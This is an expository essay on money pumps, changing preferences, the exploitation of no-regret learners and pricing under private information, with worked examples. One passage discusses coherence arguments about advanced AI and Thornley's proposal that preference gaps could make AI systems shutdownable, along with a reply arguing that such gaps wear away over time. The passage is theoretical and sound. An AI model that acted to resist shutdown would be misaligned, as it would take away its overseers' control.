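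People whose degrees of belief violate the laws of probability have a good reason to change them, but that reason doesn't extend to people whose preferences change. Pettigrew draws on results by Mark Schervish and others showing that, for each person with such beliefs, another set of beliefs would bring better results on average over the bets they might face, however the world turned out. The calculation scores those results with one fixed utility function. A person whose preferences change doesn't have one, so there is no neutral score by which steadier preferences would always have done better.

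### What each side can grant

People who think that only single decisions can be irrational can still grant that a sure loss is bad for the agent by its own standards at every stage. That gives the agent a reason to bind itself, or to practise self-control, before the offers arrive. By Hedden's own standard, an agent makes a mistake on the first day if it believes it can settle its later choices but doesn't.

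Defenders of coherence over time can grant in return that an agent without such control may decide well on each occasion and still lose, as the couple did. They can also accept that a loss is sometimes not worth avoiding. The picnic planner could protect herself by trusting an opinion she has good reason to distrust, and Rabinowicz agrees with Levi that it is unreasonable to do whatever it takes to avoid this kind of loss.

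The two sides would still disagree about someone who has little self-control and has never thought of developing more. A defender of coherence can call the lack of self-control irrational in itself. On Hedden's view, there is something to criticise only if, at some particular time, this person had good reason to decide to work on their self-control and decided not to.

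## Agents that adapt more slowly than others can trade with them

The size of an agent's losses to a money pump depends on timing. An exploiter can often make offers much faster than an agent can change its preferences or habits. Trading faster lets him take more from an agent with circular preferences, but it soon stops helping him if the agent's preferences are orderly and only change from time to time.

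### Two ways of being slow

A simple calculation with invented numbers, not a published result, illustrates the difference. A man starts with the dinner voucher he prefers, then changes his mind ten times over 30 days about whether he wants pizza or tacos. Alex has circular preferences over three computers and will take 30 days to sort them out. Neither looks ahead, both have plenty of money, and an exploiter charges them $1 a swap.

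| Offers in 30 days | Most the man can lose | What Alex loses |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $4 | $4 |
| 30 | $10 | $30 |
| 300 | $10 | $300 |
| 30,000 | $10 | $30,000 |

The man buys one swap after each change of mind and then refuses everything until the next one. With k changes of mind and a price of p per swap, he loses at most kp, however fast the exploiter is. If he would pay up to $5 for the better voucher, the exploiter could raise the price and take at most $50. Breaking a swap into smaller steps wouldn't raise this limit. The man has a single utility function between two changes of mind, so the trades he accepts between them can't cost him more than $5 altogether.

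Alex always prefers some other computer to the one he has, so he accepts every offer. If he makes n trades at a price of p each before he sorts out his preferences, he loses np, and the exploiter decides how large n is. Alex would halve his loss if he sorted out his preferences in half the time or heard half as many offers a day.

If the man changed his mind as fast as the exploiter could trade, he would want the other voucher before every offer, and he too would pay $1 each time.

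### Looking back at earlier trades

The calculation assumes that Alex keeps paying until his preferences are in order. The philosopher Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that an agent in this position can look back at its earlier trades, see where they are leading, and stop.

One way to do this is to refuse anything you rank below something you have already given up or turned down. Alex starts with C and $100 and pays a dollar for B. The exploiter then offers him A for another dollar. He prefers A to B, but he ranks A with $98 below the C and $100 he gave up, so he refuses and keeps B and $99. Backward induction led him to the same outcome, but it required him to know all the offers in advance, while this rule only requires him to remember what he has given up or turned down.

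The rule also defeats the pump that Gustafsson and Rabinowicz designed for agents with foresight. By refusing the first two offers, that agent turns down B, which it prefers to C. The rule then makes it refuse C too, so it keeps A and its $100, as a resolute agent would.

Gustafsson's complaint about sunk costs applies to this rule, since the agent refuses C only because of an option that is no longer available. That may well be irrational, but the agent keeps its money. Levy (2014), citing Schick and McClennen, points out in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* that an agent can remove the threat of a pump without fixing the irrationality behind it. If so, the threat is a weak reason for having orderly preferences, since a good memory would protect the agent just as well.

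Cubitt and Sugden (2001), in *On money pumps*, formalised this line of thought by defining what it takes for behaviour to be invulnerable to money pumps. They also defined maximal opportunism, which, roughly, stops an agent from avoiding pumps by passing up gains. They showed that behaviour can meet both requirements while satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions, and they had to add two further conditions to recover an orderly ranking of options. So invulnerability to money pumps does not by itself make an agent an expected utility maximiser.

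The usual reply to people who say they would catch on after a round or two is that other exploiters can take over. If Alex needs three trades to grow suspicious of each seller, fifty sellers can take $150 from him over the years. But this works only if his suspicion is limited to each seller. The rule above depends on what Alex has held and refused, so it applies whoever is offering. The rule fails when he forgets, or when he doesn't recognise a computer he has owned before. How quickly real people catch on has to be determined by experiment.

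### Whether losses push agents towards consistency

An agent that keeps losing money might still make its preferences consistent, even if it has other remedies. Some writers on artificial intelligence have used this idea to predict what advanced AI systems will be like. They reason that a system can lose resources and gain nothing in return unless it acts as if it were maximising expected utility, so the system or its makers will correct the fault.

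In *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), AI Impacts accepts that there is some such pressure, but says it can change an agent from within only under certain conditions. The agent must be able to detect the flaw, which may lie in the relation between many preferences that it cannot easily inspect. The realistic chance of loss must be large enough to compete with its other problems for attention. The agent must also be able to alter its own preferences, and the loss must lead it to make them more coherent. Alex could instead reason that each of his three swaps was worth more than a dollar to him, so having the same computer and $3 less must be an improvement. AI Impacts concludes that the pressure may act "for all we know, so weakly as to be often irrelevant".

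The table's two columns suggest when the incentive to reform would be strong. At 30,000 trades a month, Alex has an urgent reason to reform, if he can still afford to. At four trades a month, he might never notice his losses. The man with the vouchers has little reason to change, however fast he trades, because his losses stay small.

AI Impacts also suggests that a reformed agent is unlikely to develop an entirely new goal. For example, an agent that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one will probably settle on a rate of about twelve. A reformed agent will also waste less. A company that cycles through three chief executives with different priorities spends much of its effort undoing its own work, and would achieve more under any one of them.

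Later debate has focused on agents whose preferences have gaps. Such an agent may prefer neither A nor B without being indifferent between them, so adding a dollar to A does not make the agent prefer it. No utility function can represent these preferences. The philosopher Elliot Thornley proposed using such gaps to help design AI systems that people can shut down. If every agent had to fill its gaps to avoid losses, his proposal might not work.

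An agent with gaps in its preferences can lose by swapping A for B, with no preference between them, and then swapping B for a slightly worse version of A. But its preferences never force it to make both swaps, and the look-back rule forbids the second. Defenders of gaps add that if the agent's strict preferences are orderly and it plans ahead, it can follow the rule without ever refusing something it prefers. Gustafsson's objection is therefore much weaker here than against Alex.

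*Why Not Subagents?*, a reply to Thornley, argues that preference gaps are harmful even if nobody exploits them. Two friends, John and David, share a pizza and will swap it only for one that both prefer. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. If they have mushroom, John vetoes a swap to anchovy. If they have anchovy, David vetoes a swap to pepperoni. So if the only route from mushroom to pepperoni is through anchovy, they stay with mushroom, although both prefer pepperoni.

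Before any offers arrive, they can sign a contract under which each gives up his veto with a certain probability. They choose the two probabilities so that they end up with anchovy exactly as often as before, but with pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which they both prefer. As long as gaps of this sort remain, they can sign another contract, so a pair that keeps signing ends up choosing like a single agent with one utility function.

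This is a good argument about John and David if they agree about which offers are likely, but it is less convincing about a single agent. John and David each have a complete ranking, and each can tell that the contract benefits him. A single agent with gaps in its ranking has no parts with complete rankings of their own, and it may not prefer the contract to carrying on as before. Even without the contract, the friends keep what they started with and only miss an improvement.

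### Learners that follow long-run averages

An agent whose preferences are orderly and never change can also fall behind, because it has to learn from experience which actions will get it what it wants. When somebody changes the terms, that experience goes out of date and the agent's behaviour lags. Traders who are slow to update their quoted prices after news have a similar problem.

Researchers usually judge such learners by their regret, which in this field is an accounting measure and not a feeling. After T rounds,

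regret = (total payoff of the best single action, used in every round) − (total payoff the learner received).

A no-regret learner is one whose regret per round shrinks towards zero as T grows. Regret compares how the learner did with how it would have done by taking another action against the same sequence of prices, so it doesn't account for the possibility that someone chose those prices with the learner in mind.

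Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, showed how a seller can exploit this. They defined mean-based learners, which keep a running total of what each action has earned, or would have earned, and almost never pick an action whose total is far below the highest. Over T rounds, if one action's total is more than γT below another's, the learner picks it with probability at most γ, where γ shrinks to zero as T grows. Many standard methods are mean-based, including multiplicative weights (also known as Hedge), which gives each action a weight that grows exponentially with its total and picks actions with probability proportional to their weights.

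The question has some practical interest because advertisers bid repeatedly for space on search engines and may leave the bidding to software. Braverman and colleagues cite a study by Nekipelov and others, which found that the behaviour of most bidders on Bing was consistent with no-regret learning.

### Free at first, then overpriced

In the main example, a seller offers one item in each round. The item is worth 25 cents to the buyer in half of the rounds, 50 cents in a quarter and $1 in the remaining quarter, at random. The buyer knows the value each time and keeps a separate set of running totals for each value.

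Suppose there are 1,200 rounds. A seller who charges one fixed price can earn about $300, whether he sells every time at 25 cents, half the time at 50 cents, or a quarter of the time at $1.

The seller can do better by letting the buyer bid either $0 or $1. A $1 bid always wins the item, and the seller charges nothing for it in the first 600 rounds and $1 in the last 600.

| Value of the item | Running total for bidding $1 | When the buyer stops |
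|---|---|---|
| $1 | Rises by $1 a round, then stays level | Never |
| 50 cents | Rises by 50 cents a round, then falls by 50 cents a round | At the very end |
| 25 cents | Rises by 25 cents a round, then falls by 75 cents a round | After round 800 |

The totals in the table count what a bid of $1 would have earned in every round at that value. In the third row, the total reaches $150 by round 600 and falls to zero over the next 200 rounds. During that time the buyer pays $1 for something worth 25 cents, because bidding would still have earned more in total than not bidding.

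The seller earns $1 in each of rounds 601 to 800, for a total of $200. In the last 400 rounds the buyer still bids whenever the item is worth 50 cents or more, which is half the time, so the seller earns another $200. His total is $400 instead of $300. The buyer gains $150, all of it from free items worth $1, but would have gained $300 at a fixed price of 25 cents.

The seller can earn even more by offering more bids and staggering when each one turns from a bargain into a bad deal. Braverman and colleagues proved that he can get the buyer to take the item in every round and leave the buyer with almost none of its value. In this example, he would earn close to the full $600 that the items are worth to the buyer.

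This is not quite a money pump. A no-regret learner is compared against several actions, including never bidding, so it always ends up about as well off as if it had refused every offer, or better. The seller takes the gains from trade and leaves the buyer roughly where it started. But from round 601 onward, the buyer repeatedly loses money that it could have kept by refusing.

The buyer's persistence looks reasonable to anyone who doesn't know the seller's plan. Braverman and colleagues point out that a bidder can't tell whether the expensive rounds are the new norm or an anomaly. A learner that dropped an action after a few bad rounds would often drop good ones. But a patient learner takes longer to adapt as its record grows. In this example, when the item is worth 25 cents, every three free rounds make the buyer accept one more overpriced round later.

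A buyer who refuses to bid more than the item is worth avoids this scheme, but a seller can still profit from the lag in another way. Suppose a bid of 50 cents always wins and costs 50 cents, while a bid of 25 cents wins nothing in the first 400 rounds and wins at 25 cents after that. When the item is worth $1, the buyer could switch to the lower bid at round 401 and pay half as much. But by then the higher bid is $200 ahead in the buyer's running totals. The lower bid gains 25 cents a round and catches up only at round 1,200, so the buyer pays 50 cents throughout. The seller earns $350 in all. The best scheme against buyers of this kind is a minimum price that falls over time, with winners paying what they bid. Depending on how the buyer's values vary, it can earn many times what a fixed price would, or only a small fraction of what the items are worth.

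The seller can do this without learning anything about the buyer over the rounds, because the buyer's value is drawn afresh each time and past bids reveal nothing about the next value. This differs from the case where a seller learns a buyer's hidden value from earlier purchases.

### Learning rules that prevent this

Braverman and colleagues also found a learning rule that limits the seller to the revenue from the best fixed price, plus an amount that becomes negligible over many rounds. In the free-then-expensive scheme, the buyer with a 50-cent item keeps paying a dollar until the end. It would have done better to stop after round 800, as it does when the item is worth 25 cents. The improved rule therefore compares the buyer's results with what it would have gained from each fixed bid and from bidding as it would if the item were worth less. A buyer with no regret by this stricter standard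 gains nothing by acting as if its value were lower. Economists impose almost the same condition on an honest auction, in which nobody benefits from understating their value, and no honest auction with one buyer earns more than the best fixed price.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, extended the analysis from sales to games in general. They compare the exploiter's earnings with the Stackelberg value, the amount he could earn per round by publicly committing to one strategy, possibly a randomized one, and letting the learner choose its best response. Under mild assumptions, the exploiter can get at least about that much against any no-regret learner. In the following game he can get more. Each cell gives the exploiter's payoff first and the learner's second.

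| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiter plays Top | 0, slightly above 0 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Exploiter plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The exploiter wants the learner to play Right while he plays Bottom. But if he commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, and the exploiter loses 2. If he plays Bottom half the time or less, he can't average more than 0 whatever the learner does. So the Stackelberg value is 0.

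Now suppose the exploiter plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. In the first half, the learner settles on Left, the only action that earns anything, and the exploiter gets about 0. Middle's running total falls to −500. When the exploiter switches to Bottom, Left starts losing and its total soon drops below 0. Middle now earns 1 per round, but its total takes all 500 rounds to return to 0. Right's total has stayed at 0, so the learner plays Right, and the exploiter collects 2 per round. He ends up with nearly 1,000, an average of about 1 per round across both halves.

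The learner's payoffs and preferences are the same in round 1,000 as in round 1. It earns almost nothing in the second half because it still avoids Middle, which was a bad action in the first half. Yet it has practically no regret, since playing Middle in all 1,000 rounds would have lost 500 in the first half and gained 500 in the second, for a total of zero.

A stricter measure, swap regret, does capture the mistake. For each action, it compares the learner's payoff in the rounds when it used that action with what another action would have earned in those same rounds. Replacing Right with Middle would have earned the learner 500. Deng and colleagues proved that if a learner's swap regret per round shrinks to zero, the exploiter can't get more than the Stackelberg value. Each action such a learner plays is very nearly the best response to the exploiter's average play over the rounds in which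 the learner uses it. The exploiter therefore does no better in those rounds than he could have done by committing to that average. Computer scientists have known since 2005 how to convert an ordinary no-regret method into one whose swap regret per round shrinks to zero.

A learner with only two actions is safe with any no-regret method, because no regret then implies no swap regret. Braverman's buyer had only two bids in the first scheme and still overpaid, but its value varied from round to round. The survey *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that learners in games with private values like this need a more sophisticated version of swap regret.

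Even these guarantees only limit the exploiter to what he could get by committing to a strategy. An exploiter who gains a lot from commitment, such as a seller who can fix a price and stick to it, keeps that advantage.

### How hard it is to exploit a learner well

Even when a profitable sequence of moves exists, the best one can be hard to find. According to Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) established this for play against multiplicative weights. No efficient program can always come within a small fixed amount per round of the best possible sequence unless P = NP, meaning that computers could quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. The 2026 paper extends this result to mean-based learners in general, under a condition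 on how closely they follow the running totals, and shows that the problem stays hard if the exploiter may randomise in every round.

The proof turns a difficult network problem, finding a large group of points with no two directly connected, into a game. The exploiter must spend rounds making the learner favour certain actions before profiting from them, and some of these efforts interfere with one another. Choosing compatible actions to target amounts to solving the network problem.

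The result gives a learner only limited protection, because it concerns the hardest games and the near-best plan. A seller who wants to earn more than a fixed price would bring can give the item away for a while and then raise the price.

Learners have much better protection in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. The learner's regret limits how much the exploiter can win beyond the value of the game. For a no-regret learner, that excess is negligible per round in the long run, though it need not be zero. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) illustrates this with a goalkeeper who leans towards the side that would have been the better dive on past penalties.

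Suppose the goalkeeper chooses which way to dive using multiplicative weights, and each shot adds 0.1 to the exponent for the side where the ball went. He starts out equally likely to dive left or right. The kicker shoots left, which raises his probability of diving left to 52.5%. She then shoots right, where she has a 52.5% chance of scoring instead of 50%. That shot makes his probabilities equal again, and she repeats the pattern. Over 1,000 penalties, she scores an average of 12.5 more goals than she would against a goalkeeper who tossed a coin.

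The goalkeeper can reduce the kicker's extra goals by adjusting more slowly, as learners that expect many rounds normally do. If the size of his adjustments is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of penalties, a hundred times as many penalties bring her only ten times as many extra goals. But if he adjusted too slowly, a kicker could exploit him by favouring one side. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) links how much an exploiter can take to this inertia, which depends partly on the formula that keeps the learner from changing course abruptly.

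Learners with imperfect information can still be exploited. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* considers learners that see only noisy estimates of their payoffs and make smaller and smaller adjustments over time. Under fairly general conditions, an exploiter who plays one fixed strategy against them gains no more than a constant amount, however long the game. An exploiter who keeps varying their strategy can make gains that grow with the square root of the number of rounds, even without seeing the noise.

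The exploiter's uncertainty can help the learner more. Most of these schemes require him to know the learner's payoffs, its learning rule and the number of rounds, because he has to change his terms at the right moment. The 2026 paper on noise cites work by Guruganesh, Kolumbus and others on contracts with a learning agent, in which the employer's advantage can shrink if he doesn't know how long the relationship will last. However, Braverman and colleagues' scheme for taking nearly the whole value of the items from a mean-based buyer doesn't require the seller to know that value, because it uses the same schedule of bids and prices whatever the items are worth to the buyer.

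## How private information about preferences affects exploitation

Most exploiters need to know something about what the agent wants now or will want later, though Braverman and colleagues' seller does not. If the agent keeps this secret, a pump usually takes longer to start but often still works. Secrecy helps an agent more in ordinary bargaining, where hiding its preferences can get it a larger share of the gains from a trade.

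### What the exploiter needs to know

Pumps differ a good deal in how much knowledge they require.

| Pump | What the exploiter needs to know in advance |
|---|---|
| Selling Alex one computer after another | Nothing that he can't find out by making offers |
| The two dinner swaps | Which dinner the man prefers on the day of each offer |
| Laibson's three days of trading | How Naif weighs the remaining days at the time of each trade |
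| Charging $1 not to offer a swap on Wednesday | Which dinner the man expects to want by then |
| The picnic bets | Which later estimates the woman thinks possible, and what she infers from them |
| Free items followed by overpriced ones | The buyer's learning rule and the number of rounds |

The exploiter doesn't need a forecast in the dinner swaps because he earns a fee on each one. A bookmaker who trades at prices the agent considers fair profits only from the difference between two prices, so he must know before the first trade which way the agent's opinion will move.

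Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance of rain on Saturday, and will buy or sell for $5 a ticket that pays $10 if it rains. If a bookmaker knows that her estimate will rise to 60% tomorrow, he buys the ticket from her today for $5 and sells it back tomorrow for $6. If he knows that it will fall to 40%, he sells her the ticket today for $5 and buys it back tomorrow for $4. If he doesn't know which way her estimate will move, he may lose a dollar on either trade.

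The bookmaker needs only rough knowledge of the agent's estimates. Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, point out that he can be unsure whether her estimate today is 40% or 50%, as long as he knows that it will be at least 60% tomorrow. He offers her $5 for the ticket today, which she accepts in either case, and sells it back to her for $6 tomorrow.

*Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* credits the philosopher Ian Hacking with noticing in 1967 that no betting strategy guarantees a loss for someone who doesn't decide in advance how to respond to news, provided that their new opinions obey the laws of probability. The Dutch book arguments about learning therefore assume that the person chose a rule beforehand. If the person has no rule, a bookmaker who correctly guesses more often than not which way their opinions will change will still profit on average.

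### How offers reveal a hidden ranking

An exploiter who doesn't know how Alex ranks three computers can find out by trying to sell them to him. Alex holds C. The exploiter offers A for $1, and Alex refuses because he prefers C to A. The exploiter then offers B for $1 and Alex accepts, then A for $1 and Alex accepts again, which shows that he prefers B to C and A to B. Alex's earlier refusal showed that he prefers C to A, so the exploiter offers C for $1, and Alex pays. The exploiter can now repeat the cycle, and the first offer remains the only one that Alex refuses.

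He doesn't even need to know beforehand that Alex's preferences are circular, since an agent with orderly preferences would simply stop buying.

Keeping preferences private can prevent a pump if a wrong offer would make it fail. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's pump requires the exploiter to announce the offers in advance, and the first acceptance ends the trading. Suppose the exploiter mistakes the direction of the agent's preference cycle and offers C before B. The agent would refuse to swap A for B in the last offer, since it prefers A. It would therefore accept the earlier offer of C, which it prefers to A, and would not pay a dollar at the start to avoid that trade.

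Bookmakers can also use a cheap offer as a test. In an example from Zollman and Dorst, a woman thinks a fair coin is 50% likely to land heads. If it lands heads, tomorrow she will be certain it did, but if it lands tails, she will still think heads 50% likely. The bookmaker knows how her opinion depends on the coin, but he will see neither the coin nor her opinion. Today he pays her $5 for ten tickets that each pay $1 if the coin lands heads. Tomorrow he offers to sell one back for 99 cents.

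- If she accepts, she must be certain of heads, so the coin landed heads. He collects $9 on the other nine tickets and is $4.99 ahead.
- If she refuses, the coin landed tails. He sells her twenty tickets for $10, a fair price by her estimate, and they pay nothing. He is $5 ahead.

The woman could draw the same conclusion from her refusal. Whether she does depends on why she is still at 50%. If she has abandoned her earlier certainty that heads would convince her, she learns nothing from refusing. But she may not know how confident she is until she has to act. In that case, she learns her opinion when the bookmaker does, by noticing that she refuses. She can then work out that the coin landed tails, and she will turn down the twenty tickets.

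If the bookmaker has to fix all his offers today, he can't use a test. He can still beat the woman who abandons her earlier certainty, because he knows how her opinion will change. Today he offers a bet that pays her $2 on tails and costs her $1 on heads, or $100 if the coin lands heads and she stays at 50%. Today she is sure that this last case won't happen. Tomorrow's bet is cancelled if she is certain of heads. Otherwise it costs her $3 on tails and pays her $7 on heads, so at 50% she expects to gain $2.

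| | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Today's bet | −$1 | +$2 |
| Tomorrow's bet | Off | −$3 |
| Total | −$1 | −$1 |

No fixed set of offers guarantees a loss for the woman who merely doesn't know her own opinion.

Erratic behaviour also makes a sure loss impossible. Someone who thinks heads and tails are each 75% likely will normally pay 75 cents for a $1 ticket on each and lose 50 cents however the coin lands. If her choices are noisy, she will sometimes refuse one of the tickets, so the bookmaker can no longer be certain of a profit, though she still loses money on average.

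### Being pumped and getting a poor deal

Secrecy may be worth a lot to an agent with orderly preferences, even though the agent doesn't need it to avoid the simple pump. Suppose a buyer values an item at either $10 or $6, with equal probability, and the item costs the seller nothing. A seller who knows the buyer's value charges exactly that much and earns $8 on average. The buyer gains nothing, but this isn't a money pump, because paying exactly what the item is worth to him leaves him no worse off than refusing.

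A seller who doesn't know whether a buyer values the item at $10 or $6 has to set one price. If she charges $10, she sells half the time and earns $5 on average. If she charges $6, she always sells and earns $6. So she charges $6, and a buyer who values the item at $10 keeps a gain of $4, called his information rent. This rent averages $2 across the two kinds of buyer, which is how much the seller loses by not knowing each buyer's value.

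Secrecy doesn't always benefit the buyer. If there is more than a 60% chance that he values the item at $10, the seller earns more on average by charging $10. Neither kind of buyer then gains anything, and a buyer who values the item at $6 doesn't buy it. A seller who knew his valuation would have sold it to him for $6.

In 1988 Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed that a seller can sometimes take the whole rent without knowing any buyer's value, if the buyers' values are correlated. Suppose two neighbours each want a copy of the item. Each values it at $6 or $10, and their values match 80% of the time. The seller asks each neighbour for his value and charges him that amount. Anyone who says $6 must also take a bet, in which he wins $2 if his neighbour says $6 too and loses $8 if his neighbour says $10.

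| The buyer's real value | Average result of the bet if he says $6 | Saving on the price | Total gain from saying $6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 0.8 × $2 − 0.2 × $8 = $0 | None | $0 |
| $10 | 0.2 × $2 − 0.8 × $8 = −$6 | $4 | −$2 |

The bet is fair for a buyer who values the item at $6, but bad for one who values it at $10 and pretends to value it at $6, because his neighbour probably values it at $10 too. If each buyer expects the other to be honest, each does best by being honest, and the seller earns an average of $8 from each.

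The scheme works only if the buyers can cover their losses, don't mind the risk, and don't cooperate with each other. If their values matched only 51% of the time, the bet would have to be far larger, with $98 to win and $102 to lose. An honest buyer could then owe $108 for something worth $6 to him. In the original version, if the buyers agreed always to say $6, each would pay $6 and win $2.

### Hiding a value from a seller who will return

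A buyer who trades repeatedly with the same seller can lose his information rent by accepting a price, because the seller may charge him more next time. A short-sighted buyer can lose it almost at once. Zuo (2026), in *The Power of Menus in Dynamic Pricing*, gives an example in which the buyer can choose any fraction a of an item and pays a²/2 dollars for it. If the whole item is worth v dollars to him, he gains

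va − a²/2,

which is largest when a = v. Someone who values the item at 60 cents therefore buys 60% of it, for 18 cents. The seller now knows his value and can charge 60 cents in every later round.

A buyer who looks ahead would choose differently. Suppose the buyer who values an item at $10 or $6 meets the seller on two days. She sells one item each day and cannot commit on the first day to the second day's price. Anyone who accepts a price above $6 on the first day must value the item at $10, so she will charge him $10 on the second. If he refuses, she will assume he values the item at $6 and charge him $6.

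Let w be the weight that the buyer gives to the second day. If he values the item at $10 and pays p on the first day, he gains 10 − p that day and nothing on the next. If he refuses, he gains nothing at first and $4 later, which is worth 4w to him now. So the most he will pay on the first day is

10 − 4w.

If he cares equally about both days, he refuses anything above $6. At $6 both kinds of buyer accept, and the seller learns nothing.

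If the seller charges $(10 − 4w) on the first day, a $10 buyer pays her $(20 − 4w) over the two days, and a $6 buyer pays $6 on the second day only. She earns $(13 − 2w) on average, compared with $12 if she charges $6 on both days. Trying to learn the buyer's value therefore earns her more only if w is less than one half.

Oliver Hart and Jean Tirole introduced the standard model of this problem in 1988. *Repeated Sales with Heterogeneous Buyer Sophistication* (Patel, Pountourakis and Taggart, 2025) reports that later work has mostly reached the same conclusion, that a seller who can't commit to her prices earns much less than a fixed price would bring. The paper compares buyers whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, over two equally important days.

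| | First price | Second price after a sale | Second price after a refusal | Seller's average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All buyers are short-sighted | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.571 |
| The seller commits to a fixed price | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All buyers look ahead | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

In the last row, only buyers who value the item at more than 0.60 accept the first offer. A buyer who values it at 0.50 gains as much by waiting to buy it for 0.30 on the second day as by buying it on the first day and then finding that the price has doubled.

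Having a few short-sighted buyers can lower a seller's revenue, which falls to about 0.436 when about 63% of buyers look ahead. This happens because a refusal might come from a short-sighted buyer who really does have a low value, so a buyer who looks ahead can more convincingly pretend to have a low value by refusing.

The results are different if trading never ends. Earlier work found an equilibrium in which the seller gives the item away every day, provided all buyers look ahead and care enough about the future. Patel and colleagues found that this equilibrium disappears once some buyers are short-sighted. They describe other equilibria in which the seller learns and gets a substantial share of what she could earn with commitment, even if short-sighted buyers are very rare.

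Even when a seller commits to a pricing method in advance, a buyer still has a reason to misrepresent what the item is worth to them. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) studies sellers who announce a pricing method and then face the same buyer many times. This can happen in online advertising, where many auctions attract only one bidder.

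A buyer can exploit a seller who sets prices with an ordinary no-regret learning method. Suppose the buyer values each item at $1 but refuses every price above 5 cents. Higher prices earn nothing, so the method settles at 5 cents or less. The seller has little regret by the usual measure, because no fixed price would have earned much more against those refusals. The faster the method learns, the sooner the buyer gets the low price.

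Amin and colleagues compared the seller's earnings with what she would have earned from an honest buyer at the best fixed price. They found that her loss depends on the buyer's horizon, the sum of the weights he gives to all the rounds. If each round counts for 99% as much as the one before, his horizon is at most 100 rounds, however long the trading lasts. When values lie between $0 and $1, a seller using any pricing method loses at least a twelfth of a dollar per round of the horizon against some buyer.

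For a horizon of 100 rounds, this minimum is about $8, which is negligible over 10,000 rounds. But if the buyer is perfectly patient, his horizon is all 10,000 rounds and the minimum is about $833. It then grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the seller's average loss per round never approaches zero. She could learn his value by setting prices at random, since he would have no reason to lie if his answers didn't affect later prices, but then she couldn't use what she learned to set those prices.

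A seller can extract more money from an impatient buyer. She can start at $1 and lower the price by a small percentage after each refusal. The buyer will hold out for a while, then accept and go on accepting. *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020) explains that such methods work by limiting how often the buyer gains by lying. With each false refusal he misses a purchase now in return for lower prices later, which he values less because he is impatient. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) presented a method that deters false refusals much more effectively, and showed that no method in a broad family that includes the gradual price cut could match it.

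Menus reduce the loss further. Suppose the seller knows that the buyer's value is between 50 cents and $1. If she charges 75 cents and he refuses, she earns nothing in that round. With Zuo's method, she would instead offer half the item for 25 cents or all of it for 62.5 cents. The buyer does better with the whole item only if he values it at more than 75 cents, so she learns just as much from his choice and makes a sale either way. She repeats each menu long enough for a lie to cost an impatient buyer more than it could gain him later. Her total loss is then roughly proportional to his horizon and doesn't grow with the number of rounds. No menu can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

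None of these sellers is running a money pump, since the buyer can always refuse. But patience could help an agent with circular preferences in the same way. The agent might benefit from refusing a few swaps it wants if that would convince an exploiter that the agent's preferences are not circular.

### Hidden facts about changing preferences

When an agent's preferences will change, a seller would like to know its current ranking, how much that ranking will change, and whether the agent expects the change. The agent may keep this information private, but the seller can often distinguish between customers by offering several contracts and seeing which one each customer chooses.

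Suppose a group of customers hold pizza vouchers for Friday. On Monday they all value pizza at $5 more than tacos, and by Wednesday they will all value tacos at $5 more than pizza. Only some of them foresee the change. On Monday the seller offers two contracts, and anyone who signs neither can swap to tacos for free on Wednesday.

- Under the locked contract, the customer pays $4 and cannot swap.
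- Under the flexible contract, the customer receives $1 now and can swap on Wednesday for $4.

A naive customer expects to want pizza all week, so he takes the flexible contract, which looks like a free dollar. On Wednesday he pays $4 to swap. He ends up with tacos and $3 less, although he could have had tacos for nothing. A sophisticated customer knows on Monday that he will swap if he can. He would pay up to $5 to prevent this, so he takes the locked contract for $4. The seller earns $3 from each naive customer and $4 from each sophisticated one without needing to know which is which.

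Kfir Eliaz and Ran Spiegler analysed menus of this kind in 2006. In their model, customers differ in how likely they think their tastes are to change, and the seller can't observe these beliefs. She sells commitment to relatively sophisticated customers, while more naive customers take contracts that amount to bets they expect to win on their own future behaviour.

*Long-Term Contracting with Time-Inconsistent Agents* (Gottlieb and Zhang, 2020) examines how the effect of private information depends on which trait is hidden. In its example, a customer has a total income of 1 unit to spread over three periods, and his utility in each period is the square root of his consumption. He gives future periods half the weight of the present one, but believes that from the next period on he will weigh all periods equally. If he had to commit to a plan at the start, he would choose to consume 2/3, 1/6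 and 1/6. A firm can offer him a contract that looks exactly as good to him but contains a choice in the second period.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What he expects to choose | 0.30 | 0 | 1.85 | 2.15 |
| What he actually chooses | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.68 |

In the first period, the consumer expects to be happy to consume nothing in the second in return for a large reward in the third. When the second period arrives, he values the reward only half as much as he expected, so he takes the smaller amount available immediately. The firm keeps 0.32 of his income.

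The firm doesn't need to know how naive the customer is. This contract works on anyone who expects to give the future a weight of more than about 0.51, as long as the true weight is 0.5. But a mistake about the true weight would be expensive. A customer whose true weight is 0.6 would wait for the reward, and the firm would pay out 2.15 units in return for an income of 1.

Gottlieb and Zhang found a similar difference in contracts that run for many periods. In each period, the customer plans to cut back for a larger reward later, but then puts the sacrifice off to the next period. His consumption is therefore smooth until the last period, which matters less as the contract gets longer. The waste caused by present bias disappears as the contract grows, judged by his long-run preferences, which leave out the extra weight on the present. This remains true if firms don't know how naive customers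 are.

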